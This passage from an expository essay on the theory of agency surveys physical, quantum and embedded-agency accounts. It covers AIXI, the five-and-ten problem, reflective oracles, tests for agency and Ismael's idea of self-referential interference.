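trials, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* it is wrong no more than a fraction *ε* of the time. For *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, this comes to 148 trials.

The agent has to match each reading with the action that produced it. Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, argue that this matching orders the readings in time, so the agent's own actions serve as its clock. The agent would learn just as well if it acted at random intervals, whereas Hartle's robot used a regular clock to time its images.

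### What thermodynamics contributes

Before training, a machine that sorts pictures of sheep from pictures of goats gets about half of them wrong, and its errors have an entropy of one bit per picture. After training it makes few errors, and their entropy is close to zero. The surroundings gain entropy in return, as they do when Hartle's robot erases an image, so the machine gives off heat as it learns. It can't eliminate its errors, because a perfect record would have zero entropy, which no finite process can reach. A classical learning machine also needs some noise to move between settings, and it learns more slowly as the noise decreases.

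Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans also make a stronger claim, that a learning machine minimises its errors by minimising the energy it wastes. If so, nobody has to give the machine a goal from outside. Their calculation supports this for a perceptron, a single switch with adjustable inputs, under a feedback rule that they chose because it reduces errors quickly. In the example of the hill, errors and wasted energy go together because the energy escapes with exactly those particles that fail to return. In other cases, reducing errors can require using more energy, as when a bird explores a new valley to find out where the food is. The authors suggest that evolution favours efficient learners, so the claim might still hold in the long run, but the perceptron calculation doesn't establish that.

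### Whether causes depend on agents

In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that fundamental physics has no use for causes. Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans agree about closed systems, but look for causes in open ones. They start from the interventionist account, which says that one thing causes another if changing the first from outside, with everything else relevant held fixed, would change the probability of the second.

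A Mars rover that only watched would find that its light and temperature readings rise and fall together. It couldn't conclude that one change causes the other, because the Sun produces both. An agent with actuators can make a change and see what follows. It can then learn rules for which reading to expect after each action, and it needs nothing more to bring about the results it wants. On this account, causal relations just are the settings of the learning machine. This doesn't mean that each agent invents its own causes, since the settings are physical states shaped by experience.

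The philosopher James Woodward objected that earlier theories of this type lead to "an undesirable kind of anthropomorphism or subjectivism". Waves wore down cliffs long before there were any agents, and Woodward holds that agents exploit causal relations that exist with or without them. Once we specify the quantities, whether one causes another is an objective matter.

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, reply that their agent isn't human, so the theory doesn't give human beings a special place. Two agents with the same equipment in the same surroundings will learn the same rules, within some margin of error, even though their individual records differ. Agents with other equipment may learn different rules. For example, an agent that can only emit and detect light can't detect anything that light doesn't reveal. On this view,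 causal claims are objective in the sense that all agents who share a perspective agree about them, but Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel accept that causation needs agents of some kind.

This seems to answer the charge of anthropomorphism but not the problem of the cliffs. The agreement between agents also needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that the hill really does turn back slow particles, and would do so even if a volcano had thrown them. Evans and colleagues mention a position of Ismael's that fits this better. On this view, the world has a structure that is the same for all agents, and agents divide it into causes and effects according to what they can know and do. The learned settings would then represent causal relations rather than constitute them, and the model would still explain how a physical system could come to have such representations.

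Milburn and Shrapnel also acknowledge that their model is too simple to explain what it is for an agent to will something. Their agent can pick its actions at random while it learns, so it hardly controls them.

### Comparing alternatives takes copies

The third account, given by Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, starts from choice and sets three conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

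Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth +5 to this person and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. Real people seldom calculate like this, and the third condition requires only that they can reliably pick the best option, not that they always do.

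Adlam and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only proper sense of "agent". They cite a biologist who counts even a traumatic memory as an agent, because it maintains itself against a person's efforts to suppress it. They also borrow a scale from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been also has a basic model of its surroundings. A robot taxi that looks for a route to get it there on time has a goal, and one that weighs up time, cost and comfort has utilities. Only this last kind of system is close to what they mean by an agent.

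To compare two actions, an agent must use the same information about the world twice, once for each prediction. This is easy in an ordinary computer, but Adlam and colleagues ask whether it is possible in a purely quantum system, where neither collapse nor decoherence provides stable, definite records. The simplest such system is a qubit, whose state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two states that a measurement can distinguish perfectly, and |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of finding each.

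Suppose that a device can copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the device acts on a combination of states by acting on each part separately. It therefore turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would be in the state

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions agree only if α or β is zero. No device can copy every unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

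This makes it hard to build a world-model, because the agent can't copy an unknown state from its surroundings. It could move the state into its own memory, but then the state would no longer be in the surroundings for the agent to act on. Working out the consequences of actions is also hard, because the agent needs a separate copy of the state to try each action on. It could apply two actions to a single copy in superposition, but it couldn't tell from the result which outcome came from which action.

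Even unlimited copies of an unknown state wouldn't be enough for a quantum agent to choose the better action reliably. Suppose the agent's surroundings contain many qubits in the same unknown state, and it wants to get one of them into the state |0⟩. It can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a different copy, and a fixed operation then acts on a third copy according to the results. If the qubits are all in |1⟩, the trials show that flipping works, and the agent flips the third copy and succeeds. Now suppose that each qubit has a probability of 0.75 of being found in |0⟩. Leaving it alone is the better choice and would succeed with that probability. But the results of the trials are in superposition, and because the operation is linear, it applies a mixture of the two actions. In the circuit that Adlam and colleagues tested, the probability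 of success was 0.625, so the agent would have done better to leave the qubit alone without deliberating.

Imperfect copies help only a little. If an agent makes two copies of an unknown qubit as accurately as possible, each copy has a 5/6 chance of passing a test for the original state. The chance falls to 0.7 with ten copies and approaches 2/3 as the number grows. A randomly chosen state would pass half the time on average. Adlam and colleagues tried four circuits on 26 states, and the average success rate was around 2/3 whether the agent had perfect copies or had to make its own. With perfect copies, a circuit that tested only one action did as well as one that tested two.

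These obstacles disappear if the agent knows in advance that every state will belong to a set of perfectly distinguishable ones, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩. Decoherence supplies such a set for large objects, usually their approximate positions. People and computers can therefore be agents although they consist of quantum matter, even on the Everett interpretation. A purely quantum system could also work like a thermostat, since a single calculation needs no copies. But the result counts against theories that locate deliberation in a coherent quantum state. Some authors suggest that experiences are private because they are quantum states that nobody can copy, but then the person having the experience couldn't copy it into memory either. Evans and colleagues speculated in 2021 about a causal agent whose internal processing was a quantum computation. Such an agent would face the same difficulty if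 it had to compare actions.

The argument depends on how much reliability the third condition requires. Adlam and colleagues allow that a success rate of 2/3 might be adequate for some decisions, but they don't consider it enough for agency. Someone who requires less reliability could disagree with them about what counts as an agent and still accept everything they prove about copying.

### Where the accounts agree and where they don't

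| | Rovelli | Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans | Adlam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | external agent | no | no |
| Thermostat | internal agent | no, because it doesn't learn | no, because it only reacts |
| Bacterium | independent agent, for now | perhaps, if its adjustments count as learning | probably not |
| Chess program | internal agent | only if it learns from its own games | arguably, in a world that consists of a chessboard |
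| Person | independent agent, unless reasons fix the choice | yes | yes |

On all three accounts, an agent is an ordinary physical system that affects something outside it, whether or not the underlying laws are deterministic. Rovelli's agents and the causal agent must also be out of thermal equilibrium. Adlam and colleagues don't discuss heat, but an agent that meets their conditions needs lasting records, which on Rovelli's account also require disequilibrium. Each account assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, which is a separate problem.

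The accounts differ on whether an agent has to represent its surroundings, learn about them or compare alternatives, and on whether agency depends on who is describing the system. Rovelli says it does, because an agent in his account is a system whose workings we leave out of the description. In the other accounts, a complete description of the machine would show it learning or comparing alternatives.

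Rovelli and Ismael also disagree about noise. In Rovelli's model, random heat exchange determines what happens, and an independent agent is unpredictable by definition. Ismael's view of self-government is almost the opposite, since she holds that a self-governing system is built so that it can carry out a plan despite physical disturbances. Her view fits people better, because Nora is more of an agent if she gets to the beach despite a flooded path than if a chance event in her brain sends her there.

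Resistance to disturbance also comes in degrees, which suggests that agency does too. The bottom of the scale includes anything that acts on something else, such as the rock, which stops at the first big enough obstacle. The thermostat keeps the room warm when someone opens a window, but has only one response. The bacterium moves towards food even though the water constantly knocks it about. The chess program can adjust its plan to any legal reply, but only on a chessboard. A deliberator like Nora is at the top, because she can change her route, her plan or even her goal, and she represents her own possible actions as part of the world. Shrapnel and colleagues offer their causal agent as a simple physical illustration of this ability to represent one's own possible actions, which is central to Ismael's account of embedded agents.

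A scale like this accommodates all five cases without forcing a decision about the bacterium. But some philosophers think there is a real line to draw. In *The practical arrow*, Price distinguishes agents from mere observers, including observers that represent themselves, more sharply than Ismael does.

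## Agents that belong to the environment they model

Rovelli, Adlam and the others all assume a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Researchers in artificial intelligence theory usually stipulate this boundary. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment through one fixed channel, and the environment sends back a percept through another. The agent is a function that turns the history so far into an action, and the environment is a function that turns the history and the latest action into a percept.

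*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but nothing in it can damage his brain or change how he thinks. He therefore never has to include himself in his model of the game.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent of this kind, called AIXI. Each percept consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible up to a final step *m*. At step *k* it chooses

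*aₖ* = arg max(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] Σ(*q*) 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)).

The letters in parentheses after each maximum or sum show what it ranges over, and *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of the program *q* in bits. The last sum includes only programs for which *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₘrₘ*, meaning that a universal computer *U* outputs those percepts when it runs *q* and receives those actions.

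The rule is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI treats every program as a hypothesis about its environment, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of length. It drops the programs that don't reproduce the percepts it has had so far. Then it looks ahead to the last step, works out which final action would bring the most reward on average, and assumes that it will take that action. It repeats the calculation for the step before, and so on back to the present. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value.

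Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and one step remains. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right, and a 5-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely. Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8 and pressing right 0.2, so AIXI presses left.

Every program *q* receives the actions as inputs, and none describes where those actions come from. Suppose the computer running AIXI is on a beach below the high-tide mark. Some programs may predict that every percept will be blank once the tide comes in. But AIXI's rule still maximizes over actions at each later step, so AIXI keeps planning actions for after the computer is submerged. It can't represent the tide as destroying the process that chooses its actions.

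AIXI is also too hard to compute to appear in its own hypotheses. A computer can approximate the weights in the last sum from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't approximate AIXI's choices this way. AIXI therefore doesn't consider environments that contain AIXI agents, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

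This doesn't ruin AIXI's predictions. If a computable predictor is 100 bits long, AIXI's total loss in bits will exceed that predictor's by at most about 100. But Demski and Garrabrant note that all known results about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is on its list.

The simplest repair is to predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence, instead of treating actions as special. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent that does this, called joint AIXI. Suppose its environment copies each action, a 0 or a 1, back as the next percept. A person would soon notice the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, which no computer could generate, joint AIXI never settles into confidence that the next percept will be a copy. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose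 such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem for deterministic environments.

### Emmy's choices

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no screen or controller, is smaller than her environment, can think about and change herself, and is made of the same materials as everything else. They divide her difficulties into four overlapping problems. Two concern how an agent fits into its own picture of the world: how it can choose without a defined boundary, and how it can model a world larger than itself. The other two are how an agent can pass its goals on to a more capable successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against the whole.

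Under most theories of choice, an agent should find the action *a* with the highest *f*(*a*), where the function *f* maps actions to results. Alexei has such a function because the game turns his button presses into pictures. Emmy isn't given one, because she is part of the world and takes only one action in it. If another robot with the same program and experiences faces the same choice, it isn't clear whether *f* should vary only Emmy's action or both robots' actions.

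Self-knowledge makes this worse. The probability of a result *B* given an action *A* is *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*A*). If Emmy knows her own program well enough to work out that she won't take *A*, both probabilities are zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

### The five-and-ten problem

A robot can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the robot and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program *U* returns the value of the bill the robot takes. The robot's program *A* spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

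"if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*",

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

One would expect it to take the ten, because the ten is worth more. But in logic, "if *X* then *Y*" is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false, so it is true whenever *X* is false. Since Nora went left, "if Nora went right, she turned into a gull" is true in this sense.

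Now let *P* be the sentence "if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P* that the robot can find.
2. The robot finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The robot doesn't take the ten, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The robot can prove this too, because the reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs.
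6. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. In symbols, □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, where □ means "it is provable that".
7. So, given enough time, the robot proves *P* and takes the five.

None of these steps contains a mistake. *P* is true in the logician's sense because the robot takes the five. But the robot needed to know what it would get if it took the ten, and *P* is a false answer to that question. More thought won't help, since *P* stays true as long as the robot takes the five.

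The robot's program treats the two bills differently, because it takes the ten only by default. We could instead write a program that accepts any proof about both bills, checks short proofs first, and takes whichever bill the proof it finds shows to be better. In this simple world, that program takes the ten. But if we rewrite *U* to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the intended proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, so the robot may find the spurious proof first.

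If the robot were somewhat uncertain about its own action, it would avoid dividing by zero, but its expectations wouldn't thereby become sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that it would then be insane and much else would go wrong, so it goes left. If Nora had chosen the dunes for a reason like this, we wouldn't say she had compared the beach with the village.

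An agent could also force itself to try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict. It would soon learn that tens are worth more than fives. But a random act can have different results from the same act done as a matter of policy. A security guard who steals once, at random, may get away with it, but an employer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard disposed to steal.

The robot can identify exactly which part of the world is *A*, but it lacks a sound way to vary that part and work out what would follow. We do this easily from outside by imagining a different program in *A*'s place, but that already separates the agent from the rest of the world. People somehow manage it from inside. Someone about to take the ten may think that they would have to be blind to take the five, but this odd thought does no harm because they still rank the five lower.

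### A world too big to hold

Emmy's other problem is that she can't store her environment in full detail. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is and leave no room for anything else. So none of the hypotheses she can spell out will match the true world, and the usual guarantees about learning from evidence don't apply.

Suppose a coin is fair, but Emmy considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 18 heads makes her confident in the first hypothesis at odds of more than a thousand to one, and a surplus of 18 tails makes her equally confident in the second. If she tosses the coin for long enough, both surpluses will occur again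 and again, so she will keep switching between two false beliefs.

An agent smaller than the world could still know the true laws and the starting conditions, if they are short enough to write down. But it couldn't work out most of what follows from them, so it would face what Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of a certainty. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, is an early attempt at a theory that can. It requires only that an agent avoid bets it could have recognized as losing with a fairly quick calculation.

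Emmy also needs rougher models that contain tables and paths instead of particles, and a way to move between levels when they conflict. Nora needs only a rough model of the coast, which has a place for her only because she marked one.

### Rules that link physics to experience

An agent that believed in a physical world would have to locate itself among the objects in it, whereas AIXI doesn't because its hypotheses predict percepts directly. Naturalised induction is the problem of learning about a world that includes the learner. One proposal is for the agent to keep three things separate: what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. A robot's bridging hypothesis might be that it sees white in the top left corner of its visual field whenever the voltage in a certain sensor is above one volt. Hutter's program *s* makes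 the same kind of connection by extracting one observer's perceptions from the history of a universe.

This lets a robot test a physical theory that has no terms for experience. But it treats experiences as a separate kind of data, and the robot has to learn the bridging rule as well as the physics. If someone replaces the robot's camera, the physical theory may predict the replacement perfectly, but the old rule still refers to the discarded camera. If there is an identical robot in the next room, the rule also has to specify which of the two is having the experience. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that babies learn about the world this way.

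Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, discussed in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), doesn't use a separate bridging rule. The agent looks for its own program in the world instead of its sensations. Its hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including programs whose outputs it hasn't worked out. Roughly, a program is running in a world if the physical facts there would have to be different for its output to be different. The picture on a chess computer's screen depends in this way on the chess program's output, but a rock on the beach doesn't. The agent finds itself wherever its program is running, so a copy in the next room is as much a part of it as the one in this room.

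The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory is meant to help with worlds too big to model. A hypothesis can be a set of probabilities, and the agent chooses the action whose worst case is best. In Adlam and colleagues' example, walking to campus was worth 5 in dry weather and −5 in rain. If the bus is worth 0 and the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, the expected value of walking is between −1 and 3. Walking's worst case is below 0, so the agent takes the bus without needing a full model of the weather.

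The theory assumes that the agent knows its own source code, which people don't. It also requires that the agent's goals be about which programs run and what they output, and that the agent never prefer fewer programs to run. This last condition is hard to accept, since it seems to rule out thinking that a life of pure misery is worse than no life at all.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

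In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither ever finishes. If both could predict perfectly, whichever was going to lose would switch.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this problem with a hypothetical oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether the probability that a program *M* returns 1 is greater than *p*, even if *M* consults the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the probability is greater than *p* and 0 if it is less, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. Normally, a program that queried whether its own probability of returning 1 was greater than 0.5, and then returned the opposite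 of the answer, would produce a contradiction. Here the oracle can answer 1 half the time, so the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for all such queries at once.

With this device, an agent can be an ordinary part of a program that describes its whole world. Suppose the world pays $20 if the agent does 0 and $15 if it does 1, and the agent values these amounts at 0.8 and 0.6. We write a program *E* that returns 1 with probability

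(value of doing 1 − value of doing 0 + 1)/2 = (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4.

The agent asks the oracle whether *E*'s probability of returning 1 is greater than a half, and takes the oracle's answer as its action. Since the probability is 0.4, the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. Two such agents playing Matching Pennies will each choose heads half the time, as classical game theory recommends. But game theorists have to list the players separately from the world, while here the players are part of the world like any other object.

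This agent avoids the five-and-ten problem because it doesn't have to prove anything about the option it rejects. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues supply a second program that describes what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by 0 or by 1. So the oracle solves the problem of agents that predict one another, but not the problem of the boundary between agent and environment.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Learning agents can therefore include one another's strategies among the possibilities they consider. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a computer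 can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. This is a stronger computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, so they aren't smaller than their world in the way that Emmy is.

### Universes that generate both sides of the exchange

Meulemans and colleagues go further and remove the separation between agent and environment from the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent averages over these universes, so it predicts what it will do as well as what it will see. An earlier agent called Self-AIXI also predicted its own actions, but it kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

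When the two sets of beliefs are connected, an action can be evidence. Suppose two similar robots play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One robot's universes give a 90 per cent chance that the two will act alike. It values cooperating at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting at 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If it treated its choice as an intervention from outside, it would hold the other robot's chance of cooperating fixed. If that chance were 0.5, cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so it would defect.

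Philosophers have long argued about which calculation is rational. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the first, because an embedded agent's choice is a process within the universe, not an intervention from outside. They also show that embedded agents should often expect other agents to resemble them. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents, so an agent that considers shorter programs more likely will favour it.

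To let agents predict others who are predicting them, they introduce a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. Programs can query it for the predictions of the average over all universes, including universes that contain agents who consult the same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists, so a universe containing agents of this kind can be among the hypotheses those agents consider. However, the agents must all share one oracle and one set of starting weights, can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and are incomputable.

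A version of the five-and-ten problem remains. To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every action a nonzero probability. But it may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be strong evidence of a universe with very low rewards. It then never tries anything else, so it never finds out if the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any deterministic way of behaving is the agent's best response under some set of beliefs of this kind.

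The agent doesn't have to locate itself either, because its universes output one agent's actions and percepts, labelled as such. If the program that produces them simulates a whole physical world, it must also contain something like Hutter's *s* to pick out that agent's history. The theory removes the boundary between two programs but still distinguishes the agent's actions from its percepts.

### Entities in a lawful world

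In another approach, researchers start with a world that obeys the same laws everywhere, with no parts labelled as agents, and ask which parts are agents. In the most extreme proposal of this kind, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

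*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) works with simple worlds such as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. Biehl takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and tries to define these terms one by one. An entity is a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To test a pattern, we split it into parts in every possible way and, for each split, divide the probability of the whole pattern by the probability it would have if the parts were independent. The pattern's score is the logarithm of the smallest of these ratios, and it must be above zero for the pattern to count as an entity.

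In an example with two cells that never change, each cell independently starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pattern "the first cell is 1 now and 1 a moment later" has probability 1/2. If the two moments were independent, its probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the score is one bit, and the persisting cell is an entity. If we add that the second cell is also 1 at both moments, the whole pattern has probability 1/4. We can divide this pattern into one part for each cell. Each part has probability 1/2 and their product is also 1/4, so the ratio is 1, the score is zero, and the two cells together are not an entity.

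Biehl scores whole histories because methods that find structures at each moment and then match them up lose track of which structure is which when two collide. The standard picture of agent and environment avoids this problem only by giving the agent the same variables at all times and in every possible history. That doesn't fit Nora, who is in different places at different times and would have been somewhere else if she had gone right.

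For Biehl, an entity acts if it does different things next in the same surroundings in different possible histories. It perceives if, given the same past, different surroundings would lead it to continue differently. These definitions apply to deterministic worlds too, since the entity's own state can differ between histories. But Biehl leaves goals undefined, and the score takes far too long to compute except in very small worlds. The definitions also don't yet distinguish Nora from a soap bubble, because the bubble counts as an entity too.

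### Testing for agency

In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that comes closer to capturing goals. On their view, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. To apply the test, we change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If someone moved the beach to the end of the right-hand path and Nora heard about it, she would go right. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the rewiring beforehand, they would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room was warm. Whether the thermostat passes seems to depend on whether we count the designers' work as part of the system.

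Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that modeling agents from outside, as Kenton does, predicts what a system does without explaining how it starts an action. This seems unfair to Kenton's test, which depends on interventions, although passing it doesn't reveal the mechanism inside. In Ohmura and colleagues' own model, beliefs and desires change by their own laws and steer the body by feedback. They claim these laws are independent of the laws for the underlying parts. That may be true if the description covers only some of the parts, but if the whole system is physical, a complete description would also include whatever stores the beliefs and desires.

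David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that every test for agency depends on choices like the one about the thermostat. An agent is supposed to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have goals and adapt. To decide whether a system has these features, we first have to choose where to draw the boundary, which variables to use, which goals to take seriously and what to count as a change. They conclude that agency is relative to a frame of reference.

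Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this would make agency a feature of a perspective and not of the system. They propose a condition that they think any agent must meet, regardless of who observes it. In their hierarchy, Class I systems only pass on their input, possibly amplified or weakened. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule that can draw on memory. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done, and only these systems can be agents.

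However, we can describe the same machine in more than one of these ways. Milburn and Shrapnel's particle-firing agent changes its probability *p* of a fast shot, so its firing rule changes and it belongs in Class III. But if we treat *p* as part of the machine's memory, a single fixed rule describes how its shots and memory change together, and it belongs in Class II. Any system that obeys unchanging laws can be described by a fixed rule in this way. Kagan and colleagues themselves list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in Class II.

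Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, put numbers on agency, but their measure also depends on a frame. They start with a system's state *S*, its action *A* and the next state *S′*, and write *H* for uncertainty. Their conditions are:

- **Choice.** The state leaves the action partly open, so *H*(*A* | *S*) > 0.
- **Effect.** The action helps to predict the next state, beyond what the present state already reveals.
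- **Asymmetry.** Δ*H* = *H*(*S′* | *S*, *A*) − *H*(*S*, *A* | *S′*) is not zero, which means that predicting forwards and inferring backwards are not equally uncertain.

Δ*H* was almost exactly zero for a simulated double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another) and −0.56 for a simulated running robot. However, Δ*H* simplifies to *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S*, *A*). If the state is equally uncertain at both steps, this equals −*H*(*A* | *S*), so the third condition adds nothing to the first.

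Hafez and colleagues included both rods in the pendulum's state and gave it no actions. We could instead treat the upper rod as the system and the lower rod's position and speed as its "action". The upper rod's state does not fully determine this action, and the action affects where the upper rod goes next. The pendulum then meets all three conditions, although only our description of it has changed.

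Abel and colleagues therefore seem to be right that these tests depend on a frame, but this doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. Alice's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once we have chosen one, anyone with a radar gun can measure it. Similarly, Kenton's test has a definite answer once we have decided what to count as a system and its actions. A system bounded by Nora's skin would change its route for many different reasons, while one made up of her left arm and a nearby fence post would not.

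## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Suppose Nora, still at the fork, wants to know where the sea will be in an hour and where she will be. She can look up the sea in a tide table, but no table could give her own location in the same way, because where she ends up depends on which path she takes, and that depends partly on what she is thinking now. If she concludes that she will be on the beach and finds the prospect dull, she may go to the village instead.

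### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

Ismael calls this interference. *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael 2024, online August 2025) explains it mainly through examples and contrasts it with two more familiar obstacles to knowledge.

- **Ignorance.** A wall blocks someone's view, or a thing lies beyond their horizon. The thing is there whatever they think about it.
- **Disturbance.** Someone opens the fridge to see whether the light is on, or lets air out of a tyre while attaching a pressure gauge. The light and the tyre were in some definite state beforehand, but the measurement doesn't reveal it.
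- **Interference.** A published election forecast changes how people vote. The forecasters can't treat the result as a fact that stands apart from their forecast, because the forecast helps to produce it.

A forecast can sometimes be correct even though publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that the candidate gets 60 − 0.2*x* per cent of the vote after a published forecast of *x* per cent. A forecast of 60 would reduce the share to 48. A forecaster who accounts for this effect can correctly predict 50, since publishing that figure results in a share of 50.

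Interference also varies in strength. Nora's decisions don't affect whether the sun rises tomorrow, but they strongly affect whether she raises her hand in the next second and, somewhat less strongly, what time she gets up in the morning. Unlike cosmologists, stock-market analysts can't safely ignore the effects of their own forecasts.

### A question with no true answer and a question with no false one

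Ismael imagines a computer that stores everything scientists know and displays its answers on a screen. Someone asks it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "no", then its answer is "no", so the correct answer was "yes". If it displays "yes", then its answer isn't "no", so "yes" is false.

More information wouldn't help the computer, even though the question is about an ordinary physical fact, which pixels on a screen are lit. Another computer could answer it truthfully, and so could this one a minute later. We also can't easily exempt this fact from what the computer has to predict, because other facts depend on it. A camera may record the screen, and someone in the room may tell a friend what it showed.

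The word "you" matters here much as "I" did in the supermarket. If we replaced "you" with a description of the screen's location and the exact time, the computer would still be bound to answer falsely, but it could recognise this only if it knew that the screen was its own.

Now suppose the question is "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Whether the computer displays "yes" or "no", its answer is true. If the question is "What word are you about to display?", every word is a true answer. Ismael calls this positive interference, and the earlier case negative interference. When every answer is true, the computer can choose one for its effects. If displaying "open" unlocks a door and the computer's goal is to unlock it, the computer can give "open" as a true answer.

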